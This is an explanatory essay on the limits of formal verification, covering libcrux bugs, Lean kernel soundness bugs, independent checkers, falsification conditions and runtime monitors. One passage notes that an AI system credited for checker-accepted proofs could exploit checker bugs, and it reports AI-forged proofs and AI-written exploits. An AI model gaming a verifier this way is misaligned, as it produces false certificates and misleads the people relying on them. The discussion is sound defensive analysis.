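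*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen bugs in libcrux and its companion library hpke-rs, eleven of them new. It sorts them by the *verification boundary*, the line between parts covered by checked proofs and parts that people trust without them.

Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One made decryption fail in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects against quantum computers. Another reset a counter to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which made hpke-rs reuse nonces, the mistake that had broken Wi-Fi's encryption. Verified code can also do little for the code around it. In a third case, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code that called it crashed instead of passing the error on.

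The other four bugs were in specifications and proofs. One concerned rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space, it compresses each number to *d* bits and later scales the compressed number *x* back up:

decompress(x) = 3329x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Integer division discards the remainder, so programmers round by adding half the divisor before dividing. Here the divisor is 2ᵈ, but the specification added 1664 instead of half of 2ᵈ. 1664 is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and somebody had apparently copied it from there.

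| d = 1 | By the specification | By the standard |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | (0 + 1664) / 2 = 832 | (0 + 1) / 2, which gives 0 |
| x = 1 | (3329 + 1664) / 2, which gives 2496 | (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665 |

libcrux's Rust code uses the right constant, so this error did not give users wrong results. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's firm, claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input when *d* is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11. That is an overstatement for 11, where the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero. It is correct for the other four.

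Nobody could have completed the proof, because code that returns 0 cannot be proved to return 832. The post is therefore wrong to warn that a completed proof would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Trying to check the proof would have exposed the mistake in the specification, which had been there since the first version in August 2024. No one tried, because the build settings admitted the module that connects the code to the specification, meaning that its proofs were accepted without being checked. The missing check also hid a second error, in which the specification added two polynomials written in incompatible forms.

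The false statement was in a different module. One function reads 24 bytes as sixteen 12-bit numbers, but a supporting theorem stated that each number fits in a single bit. This is false when every input bit is 1, because all sixteen numbers are then 4095. The theorems for 1-bit, 4-bit and 10-bit numbers in the same file have the correct bounds of 1, 4 and 10, so a developer probably copied the 1 and forgot to change it. A change described in its title as removing an `admit` introduced the error in March 2025.

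F* did not complain because the module was on a list of slow modules, which the build admitted unless somebody switched on full checking. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automatic job that did. The module's status depended on where one looked:

| Source | Status of the module |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Verified for correctness |
| Comment at the top of the file | "Lax", F*'s name for a check that skips the proofs |
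| Build settings | Admitted by default |

This comparison takes a few minutes per module and requires no cryptography. When the three conflict, the reviewer should rely on the build settings, because they determine what the checker does.

### Cryspen's account

Symbolic Software published its first findings on 5 February 2026. Its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) also criticized Cryspen over an earlier bug, which had made libcrux produce different keys on different machines from the same starting value. Cryspen had fixed the bug in late 2025 but, according to the post, left an outsider to file the security advisory.

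Cryspen replied a week later. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that the company would be very interested to hear of any. He acknowledged two of the reported bugs, both in unverified code, and took the blame for the one that depended on the machine. He also wrote that not all of libcrux is verified, that the library is still in pre-release, and that users have to trust the Rust compiler, hax, F* and the system libraries. Developers had twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library that he had worked on.

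Symbolic Software published the ML-KEM findings the same day. It complained that Bhargavan had left out four of the six bugs known by then, including the repeated nonces. It also reports that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes on the grounds that they were made in bad faith, and merged the same fixes four days later under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in his post, though he asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Both firms sell security work, so neither is a neutral judge of the other.

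Whether Bhargavan's sentence was true depends on what "verified code" means. If a module whose proofs nobody runs is unverified, the false theorem was not in verified code and the sentence can be true, but the documentation was wrong to list the module as verified. If such a module still counts as verified, the documentation was right and the sentence was false. Kobeissi describes these bugs as having "escaped formal verification", which slightly overstates the verification, since nobody ran the checker on those proofs.

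The firms also disagree about how much of the code was checked. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any proposed change. According to Symbolic Software, no automatic job ever checked the slow modules. Anyone with a copy of the repository from that week can settle this by reading the build settings. Bhargavan's post has no later correction, but it does say that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to make the guarantees clearer.

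Nine of the thirteen bugs were in the unverified code around the verified core, which fits Bhargavan's account of where most bugs turn up. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed significantly in how they managed these failures: whether they systematically documented what they had proved, ran the proofs automatically, and told users where the verified part ended. A small company can do all three without proving anything new.

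### What a small kernel buys

A checked proof is only as reliable as the checker. Lean keeps the part that has to be trusted, the kernel, small. Proofs in Lean may come from a person, a language model or a large automatic search program, but each ends up as a fully written-out proof that the kernel checks step by step. A mistake in the search program therefore wastes time without producing a false theorem. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), release notes from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a mistake of this kind in Lean's automatic prover `grind`, which sometimes mistook two ways of writing the same value for two different values. In one case this led to a bad proof, and the kernel rejected it.

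F* and the verification language Dafny translate what has to be proved into logical formulas and send these to a *solver*, usually Z3. If the solver reports that a formula always holds, the tool ordinarily accepts the result without having a small kernel check the steps. The trusted base therefore includes the solver and the translation, both large programs. Lean FRO, which promotes a rival, accurately remarks in slides from June 2026 that "Dafny has a vast TCB" (trusted computing base). For libcrux, the trusted base also includes the step from Rust to F*, which hax performs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five programs that hid a security gap but passed their tests and went through hax without a warning.

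Mistakes can go undetected in more places when the trusted base is larger, but a larger base doesn't make the theorem false. None of the four specification and proof errors in libcrux came from a wrong solver result. In the case of the false bound, the default settings made F* accept the solver's part of the proof without running the solver.

### Whether the theorem on the screen is the one checked

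*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Robert Pollack, 1998) distinguishes whether a formal proof is valid, which a simple independent program can check, from whether the theorem it proves is the one the reader believes it is. People read text that another part of the system produces from the kernel's internal form of the theorem, and that text can mislead them.

Lean lets authors define their own notation. Suppose a proof file about the lift defines "motor off" as another way of writing "true". Lean can then display the theorem as "if the door is open, then motor off", although the kernel has checked only "if the door is open, then true", which holds for every lift. A second kernel would also correctly accept the proof, because kernels don't check notation. Readers can catch hypotheses added from elsewhere in the file by reading the statement that Lean prints, as with SP1's SLTI instruction,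 but an author who controls the printing can still mislead them.

The remedy is for the reader to write the theorem statement. A Lean tool called comparator takes the reader's file stating the theorem and someone else's file claiming to prove it. It checks that Lean's internal versions of the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then has the kernel check the proof in a separate process. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) calls this the recommended way to check proofs that might be dishonest. The reader still has to get the definitions right. If the reader's file describes a two-byte load as reading one byte, comparator will check the proof against the wrong statement.

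### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean that contained no `sorry`. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), no axioms were reported for it, and it passed Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It looked genuine at every step of the procedure above.

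The proof was false. It exploited a *soundness bug*, a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something untrue. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to Lean's kernel, reduced it to a short proof of "false", and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and it shipped the same day in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In August the flaw was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, accompanied by VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

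Roughly, the kernel did not check part of certain complicated data type definitions, so it missed a malformed expression placed there. Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the bug, because another part of Lean checks definitions before the kernel receives them. The forgery bypassed that check by using a program to send its definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept that particular malformed expression. Its developers had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the forgery passed only an older version. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a Tildes post with excerpts from the developers' account, reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested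 that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

Of the established checkers, only an up-to-date Nanoda would therefore have stopped the forgery. Comparator, which then relied on the official kernel, did not help. Brossard found that leanchecker, which replays a finished proof through the official kernel, also accepted a false proof built on the same bug. lean4lean had the same flaw because the relevant code came from the official kernel.

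Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3 and then Lean, commented that "This is going to keep happening", since AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs. According to the postmortem, the error was in the program, not in the logic behind Lean, and independent checking still works because the forger needed two distinct bugs. Lawrence Paulson, a creator of the rival system Isabelle, pointed out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

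### What a second checker catches

In the weeks after the forgery, people looked for more bugs and found them, which provided an unplanned test of how much a second checker helps. Lean FRO lists five soundness bugs among the fixes in version 4.33.0, including the one behind the Collatz forgery, and two of the five affected people who used comparator without another checker. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes several more and notes which of them Nanoda shared. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, from a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, adds a case in the other direction.

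| Flaw | Official Lean kernel | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined part of a definition (the Collatz forgery) | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it in older versions, through a different bug |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it too |
| Stored comparisons whose result depended on their order | Accepted the false proof | Rejected it |
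| Counter overflow in the software that Lean runs on | Could accept a false proof | Not affected |
| Wrong built-in rule for whole numbers | Rejects the false proof | Accepted it until its developers fixed the bug |

Nanoda did best on flaws below the level of logic because it doesn't use Lean's runtime or the arithmetic library GMP. The runtime is Lean's supporting software, and kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an overflow in it, found through the verified compression program lean-zip. Older versions of GMP could make Lean's kernel miscalculate. Nanoda did worse on the faulty test for propositions, where both programs had made the same logical mistake. Two teams that implement the same difficult rule from the same description may well misread it in the same way.

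Independence is a matter of degree, and a third checker can be worth running even if it derives from the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as not really independent because it derives from the official kernel, and lean4lean did share the Collatz bug. But Lean's developers believe that it did not have the faulty test for propositions that the other two checkers had.

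Checking a proof takes little time. In the Arena's timings, the official kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 34 minutes, and Nanoda does it in 16. A project that has spent months on its proofs has time to run such a check for every release.

Since July, Lean's developers have turned the Collatz bug into a permanent test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the repaired official kernel, Nanoda, lean4lean and several newer checkers all reject the forged proof, while one deliberately simple checker neither accepts nor rejects it. The official kernel also now double-checks some of the rules it generates. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* and *Checker "nanoda"* show both programs rejecting all 97 false proofs in the collection. This is reassuring about known bugs, but the collection grew out of bugs that people had already found, so a perfect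 score is little evidence about undiscovered ones.

A second kernel can catch errors in the first one's code and in the software beneath it. It cannot catch a wrong specification, an empty theorem or misleading notation, because it checks the same theorem. It also reads a file that Lean exports, so the reviewer has to trust the exporting program to write out the right theorem. A second kernel doesn't help with modules that the project never checks at all, and one working checker would have been enough to catch libcrux's false bound.

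### Proofs that nobody wrote by hand

According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because almost nobody was trying to break the kernel. A mathematician's mistake usually produces a proof that fails. Getting a false proof past the kernel requires an odd expression that no one would write by accident, and people who wanted to know whether their theorem was true had no reason to construct one.

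By contrast, if an AI system is trained or instructed to produce accepted proofs and gets credit whenever the checker accepts, a bug in the checker is as useful to it as a proof, and may be easier to find. Models can find such bugs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another that the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. These bugs were reported, but someone who wanted a forged certificate for a piece of software would not report the bug they used.

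More people also now rely on proofs that no human has read. For September 2026 alone, Lean FRO lists Anthropic's announcement of a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a new result on the gaps between prime numbers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to establish. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* accepts solutions automatically once they pass comparator. The checker may be the only thing that has examined the steps of a long machine-written proof. Readers of a proof written by a person have some protection even if the checker fails, because the author understood the argument and colleagues can question it.

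For such proofs, the reviewer should treat the author as a possible adversary, even if nobody intended to cheat. That means stating the theorem independently, using comparator with at least one other checker, and keeping these tools up to date. A proof that an ordinary programmer wrote for a lift controller is unlikely to contain a kernel exploit, so a clean rebuild and an axiom list find more of the likely problems there.

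### Recording what is left

The last step is to write down what the result still depends on. For the lift, if its theorem were in Lean, the record might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Proof of controller version 3.2, at a named revision, rebuilt from scratch on 5 October 2026 |
| Checkers | Lean 4.35.0; Nanoda, revision 0da9f98 |
| Accepted without proof | Lean's three standard axioms; no unfinished proofs; no skipped modules |
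| Statement | Written by the reviewer and matched by comparator |
| Still trusted | The definitions in the statement, the export program, the absence of a flaw that defeats both checkers, the computer that ran them, and the compiler that builds the controller |

The version numbers matter when somebody announces another soundness bug. Brossard advises organizations that use Lean for critical systems to rerun their existing proofs on the repaired kernel. A proof that passes again did not depend on that bug, and the owner can record the new version and the date. If a proof fails, the owner has to treat the theorem as unproved until someone finds out why.

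## Writing conditions that would falsify the claim

A project can have a sound theorem, an accurate list of assumptions and a freshly checked proof, and still publish a claim that nothing could refute, such as "The controller is formally verified and safe." The remedy is to publish a *falsification condition* beside the claim. This is an observation, named in advance, that would oblige the author to withdraw or narrow the claim.

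### The form of a condition

A complete condition has five parts:

- **Observation:** what somebody would see.
- **Threshold:** how much of it, or how often.
- **Period:** when the watching starts and ends.
- **Watcher:** who looks, and with access to which records.
- **Consequence:** the sentence that the author then withdraws, or the narrower one that replaces it.

It is easy to forget to say who will watch for a violation. The lift manufacturer's claim about the north wing had the other four parts, but if only the manufacturer's staff can read the position log, a car that moves with its door open may never count against the claim. An insurer or an inspector hired by the owner would have less reason to overlook the violation.

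Here are three sentences that no observation could refute, each with a condition that would make it testable. The last assumes that the building's owner has moved the mechanics' passcode off the computer that drives the lobby display.

| Vague sentence | Observation and threshold | Period | Watcher | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our virtual machine runs RISC-V correctly." | One short legal program, using only the listed instructions, gets a wrong result or no certificate | From release until support ends | An outside tester with the public certification tests | If the result is wrong, withdraw the sentence. If only the certificate is missing, narrow it to "we know of no wrong result that it certifies" |
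| "The door sensor is highly reliable." | The sensor reads "closed" once in 3,000 tests with the door held ajar | Each annual inspection | An inspector hired by the owner | Withdraw "tests support an error rate below one in a thousand" |
| "No realistic attacker could get the passcode." | A tester who controls the display's software states the passcode | 30 days after each software update | A security firm chosen by the owner | Withdraw "the display's software cannot reveal the passcode" |

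SP1's failure on the JALR instruction would have met the condition in the top row. The developers would have had to narrow their claim, because SP1 crashed on the program instead of certifying a wrong result.

### Why the author has to write it first

After a failure, people can redefine "verified" to exclude whatever broke. Suppose Cryspen had published a list of libcrux's verified modules beforehand and promised to withdraw its statement about bugs if anyone found a false theorem in one of them. Both sides of that dispute could then have settled it by checking whether the affected file was on the list.

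Such a redefinition may be honest, but if every failure moves the faulty part out of the "verified" category, "verified code has no bugs" becomes true by definition, and Herley's objection to unfalsifiable security claims applies to it. The condition should therefore name a version and list the files it covers, and the author should publish it somewhere that keeps old copies. The author may write a different condition for the next version, but the old one still applies to the old version.

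Thresholds and time periods also need to be set in advance, because otherwise people can choose them to fit the results. For example, a manufacturer can always report zero failures by starting the count the day after the latest one.

### Naor's public challenges

A stolen passcode may leave no trace, so the condition in the bottom row requires somebody to try to steal it. Cryptographers have the same difficulty, since a criminal who breaks a cipher has good reason to keep quiet. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) proposed classifying cryptographic assumptions by how easily somebody could show them to be false. It begins with an imaginary conversation in which Alice shows Bob a new signature scheme and the assumption behind its security proof. Bob has to ask whether her assumption is weaker than "this signature scheme is secure", because the proof is circular if it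 isn't.

Naor considers assumptions of the form "no attacker who runs for at most time *t* can solve a random problem of size *n* with probability greater than ε". Such an assumption is *efficiently falsifiable* if there is a way to generate public challenges that meets four requirements. The requirements use δ for the small probability that a challenge goes unsolved even though the assumption is false.

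1. Generating a random challenge takes time polynomial in *n*, log 1/ε and log 1/δ.
2. Checking a proposed solution takes time polynomial in the same quantities.
3. If the assumption is false, some solver finds an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the running time of the attack and in those quantities.
4. Anybody who can solve random challenges can also break the original assumption, with a running time and success rate polynomially related to theirs.

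The logarithms limit how much computation the checking takes. If ε is one in a trillion, log 1/ε is only about 40 in base 2, so the amount of computation depends on 40 rather than a trillion. The fourth requirement excludes challenges that somebody could solve without showing anything about the assumption.

Factoring qualifies. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can recover two large random primes from their product. Anyone can check an answer by multiplication, but publishing one product and waiting may not reveal that the assumption is false. Suppose ε is one in two million and an algorithm can factor only one product in a million. The assumption is then false, yet the algorithm would almost certainly fail to factor a single published product.

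Naor's solution is to let the solver choose which number to factor. The challenge consists of a hash function, which turns a long number into a short code, and a target code. The solver wins by finding two primes of the right size whose product has that code. So many products share the code that some of them are probably easy to factor, and the solver can try them all. The checker only has to confirm that the two numbers are prime, multiply them and compute one hash.

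The "knowledge of exponent" assumption does not qualify as falsifiable. Somebody publishes *g* and *h* = *gˣ* modulo a large prime, keeping *x* secret, and an attacker produces a pair *gᶻ* and *hᶻ*. The only conceivable way to do this is to choose *z* first, so cryptographers assume that whoever produces such a pair must know *z*. Formally, for every algorithm that produces these pairs, another produces the same pairs together with *z*. To refute this, a critic would have to present a program that produces such pairs and show that no algorithm can extract *z* from it. The defender can always reply that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Naor could not place this assumption even in his weakest category, "somewhat falsifiable", where the checker may have to run the attacker's whole program.

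The passcode test meets some of Naor's requirements. The owner can easily check the tester's answer because they know the passcode. But the test fails the third requirement, because the display might leak the passcode without the tester finding out how in 30 days. One success would refute the claim, but a month without one would only weakly support it. Naor acknowledges a similar limit in his own scheme, which doesn't consider how long and how hard people have tried to break an assumption.

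### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes SPIs as a link between the safety case and data from the running product. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity and a threshold, where comparing the two bears on a particular claim in the safety case.

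Somebody building one might proceed as follows:

1. Choose a claim, such as "the car's sensors together detect pedestrians reliably enough for city streets".
2. Choose something to measure that bears on it, such as the share of pedestrians that camera 1 misses. The figure has to come from measurement and not from theory.
3. Work out the threshold from the rest of the design. A camera that misses 1 per cent may be good enough if the radar detects those pedestrians, and not otherwise.
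4. Compare the two. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers have to find out what the safety case overlooked.

A number is a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if it has a threshold and is tied to a claim. Koopman and Kane's example of a number that doesn't qualify is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. An SPI can also give early warning, since missed pedestrians are likely to show up in the data before a collision does.

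Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. Koopman and Kane point out that a single incident may be the one the safety case allows. If incidents occur independently at exactly the allowed rate, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres has a 63 per cent chance of at least one, but only a 2 per cent chance of four or more. Four would therefore be a reasonable threshold for that distance. Two incidents in the first 10 million kilometres would be even stronger evidence against the claim, because the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent.

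A safety performance indicator (SPI) supplies the observation, the threshold and the claim. Its definition does not require an outside observer or a public withdrawal of the claim, so a manufacturer could meet it in private. The result also does not have to be a yes or no. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses measurements from an autonomous aircraft taxiing example to revise the estimated risk.

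### ModelPlex

Fleet data arrive too late to help a machine that is about to fail. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving a runtime monitor from a verified model of a computer-controlled machine. The monitor is a small program that detects when the machine stops behaving as the model describes.

Their running example is a water tank. In slightly simplified terms, the tank holds at most *m* litres and currently contains *x*. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures *x* and sets the net flow *f* in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model requires

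−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The theorem is that a tank that starts with between 0 and *m* litres never overflows. After *t* seconds, where *t* is at most ε, the tank contains *x* + *ft* litres. Since *f* is at most (*m* − *x*)/ε, *ft* is at most *m* − *x*, so the tank contains at most *m* litres.

It would be simple to monitor the safety property itself and raise an alarm when the contents exceed *m*, but by then the water is on the floor. ModelPlex checks something else, namely whether the model could have produced the latest change. The method has four steps:

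1. Write the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one" as a logical formula.
2. Before the machine runs, use a theorem prover to reduce this formula to ordinary arithmetic. The original contains differential equations and free choices, which would take too long to work through while the machine is running. The prover also produces a proof that whenever the arithmetic holds, the original formula does too.
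3. While the machine runs, insert each new pair of readings into the arithmetic.
4. If the arithmetic fails, switch to a fallback action that the model's proof showed to be safe.

For the tank, write *x⁺* for the new reading and *t* for the time since the previous one. The monitor then checks that

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + ft
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 97, and every 5 seconds the controller chooses a flow of up to 0.6 litres per second. It chooses 0.4, so the tank should contain 99 litres at the next reading, but the sensor reads 99.5. The tank hasn't overflowed, so an alarm on the safety property would not go off. The monitor does report a violation, because about 0.1 litres per second more is coming in than the model allows, perhaps through a leaking valve.

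If the controller had chosen 0.6, the same leak would have brought the tank to 100.5 litres before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks each command against the worst deviation engineers consider possible. With a deviation of up to 0.1 litres per second, the command must satisfy 97 + 5(*f* + 0.1) ≤ 100, so *f* can be at most 0.5. A separate *controller monitor* compares each command with the model's limits before the valves move, so engineers can use an unverified controller.

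The guarantee depends on the real deviation staying within the chosen bound. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far the machine can depart from the model. The monitor would still detect departures at each reading, but it could not rule out problems between readings. The guarantee also depends on the sensors, whose readings are never exact, so the monitor has to allow some slack around the expected level. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

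A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is safe. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it was dropped from. To keep the proof simple, he assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor derived from this proof requires the ball to leave the ground as fast as it arrived, and every real ball violates that. But a ball that loses speed also never rises above its starting height, so the violation refutes only the claim that the proof applies to that ball. A falsification condition that uses a monitor should therefore treat an alarm as evidence against the claim that the proof applies. The safety claim needs to be withdrawn too only if the result depends on the violated assumption.

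### What a clean record supports

Suppose that nobody observes a failure during the whole period. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is at most 5 per cent when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For *p* = 0.001, the required number of trials is 2,995, so the sensor test above uses 3,000. For small *p*, the required number is close to 3 divided by *p*.

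| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 299 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 2,995 trials |
| 1 in a million trials | About 3 million trials |
| 1 in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

People then say that the test supports a rate below *p* "at 95 per cent confidence". This means that if the true rate were *p* or higher, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below *p*. That conclusion would also require a judgement, made before the test, about how likely different rates were.

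The calculation is valid only if testers don't restart the count after a failure. If the true rate is one in a thousand, each start has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2,995 clean trials. After 14 starts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is more than 50 per cent, even if the repairs between them made no difference. Testers can plan from the beginning to tolerate one failure, but they then need about 4,750 trials.

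The bottom row of the table matters because aircraft and similar systems have requirements of that order. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years.

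They also examine two possible ways around this problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

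The other is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it predicts. For very reliable programs, no feasible test would show whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli write that in experiments on such models "negative results are possible, but never positive results". If the versions really failed together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than calculated, a test lasting a hundred years would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

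Formal verification has the same problem. According to Butler and Finelli, no experiment can establish whether it works better than voting at these levels, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. A developer who claims that a proof has reduced the failure rate to one in a billion hours cannot support that claim with test results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence. Combining several kinds raises the level of dependability that people can justify, but not by enough. A record without failures also supports only a limited prediction. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after *t* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). Under that assumption, a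 system that has run for ten years without failure has a 50% chance of surviving the next ten.

A record of failure-free operation applies only to the conditions it came from. A program may crash on the input 9 even though it handles 10, unlike a bridge, which will carry nine tonnes if it carries ten. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), Littlewood and Strigini warn that failure-free operation in one setting usually cannot support a claim about another, even a similar one.

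Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for the one-in-a-billion requirement. This approach might suit an emergency shutdown system if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. It doesn't help with a flight controller, which processes ten or more inputs every second.

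### The chance that the proof is flawed

A proof seems to avoid all this, because it covers every input at once. But people can be wrong about whether they have a valid proof of the right property. Let *q* be the probability that something is wrong, such as a bug in the proof checker, a mistaken specification or a false assumption. If nothing is wrong, the failures that the theorem excludes cannot happen. Therefore

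P(failure) = q × P(failure, given that something is wrong).

Suppose reviewers put *q* at 1 per cent. To claim one failure in a billion hours, they would have to know that even the flawed system fails no more than once in ten million hours. Testing that would take about 3,400 years. A proof can greatly reduce the estimated risk, but the estimate cannot be zero while anyone doubts the proof.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to use such a probability in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. One is complex, and its developers have tested it. The other is simple enough that a proof might have made it perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the tested channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 per cent chance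 of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs is unsafe, because a difficult input may cause both to fail. Here the other channel's failure rate can be multiplied by the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, since that chance doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The result is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the other does. But engineers who misunderstood the plant may have been too optimistic about both channels as a result, and multiplying their estimates would then understate the risk.

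No experiment measures *q* directly, so reviewers have to estimate it, perhaps from how often similar proofs have turned out to be defective. They can then update the estimate by testing the system. Suppose they start with *q* at 10 per cent and believe a flawed system would fail on one demand in 1,000. After 2,995 demands without a failure, *q* falls to about 0.6 per cent. If they believe instead that a flawed system would fail on one demand in a million, the same result leaves *q* close to 10 per cent. Testing is therefore more likely to expose a defective proof when the system fails often than when it fails only in rare cases.

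### Claims that cannot wait for an accident

For some safety claims, the observation that would refute the whole claim is the disaster itself, such as a reactor meltdown, so waiting for it is not an acceptable test. A proof makes it possible to test the claim in parts. If the theorem is valid and its property captures the harm, the harm can occur only if the system departs from the model or an assumption is false. Either problem can often be detected earlier, in a setting where it hurts nobody.

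Naor uses a similar idea to decide which security proofs are interesting. He writes that a proof is worth having if it uses an assumption that can be efficiently falsified to establish a security requirement that can't. For the lift, "the sensor never reads 'closed' for an open door" is a better claim to test than "no passenger will ever fall". Any assumption in the table whose breach would be visible can have its own falsification condition.

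The tests have to include situations in which the assumption could fail. In normal service the door is nearly always closed when the sensor reports that it is, so a million journeys may include hardly any occasions when the sensor could have reported an open door as closed. A mechanic can create those occasions by holding the door ajar. On a test rig that repeats this every ten seconds, 3,000 trials take a little over eight hours.

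Harm can still occur without warning in three ways. An assumption may be missing from the list, so nobody monitors it. An assumption may fail without anyone noticing, as when a program learns a secret by timing its own reads. Or the harm may require two safeguards to fail together, which happens so rarely that testing each one separately reveals little about joint failures. The voting programs failed because of this last problem.

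Designers can sometimes make a hidden failure visible, for example by adding a second door sensor of a different type so that the log records a disagreement when one reading is wrong. If that isn't possible, the owner can make the first failure harmless, for instance by running the lift for several months with sandbags instead of passengers. This evidence needs the caution that Littlewood and Strigini recommend, because sandbags don't lean on the doors as passengers might.

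## Searching for counterexamples before relying on the proof

A falsification condition takes effect once people start relying on a claim. Before then, someone can look for the observation that would refute the claim. Safety engineers search the argument for gaps, and testers search for inputs that make the machine misbehave.

### Attacking a claim, its evidence and the step between them

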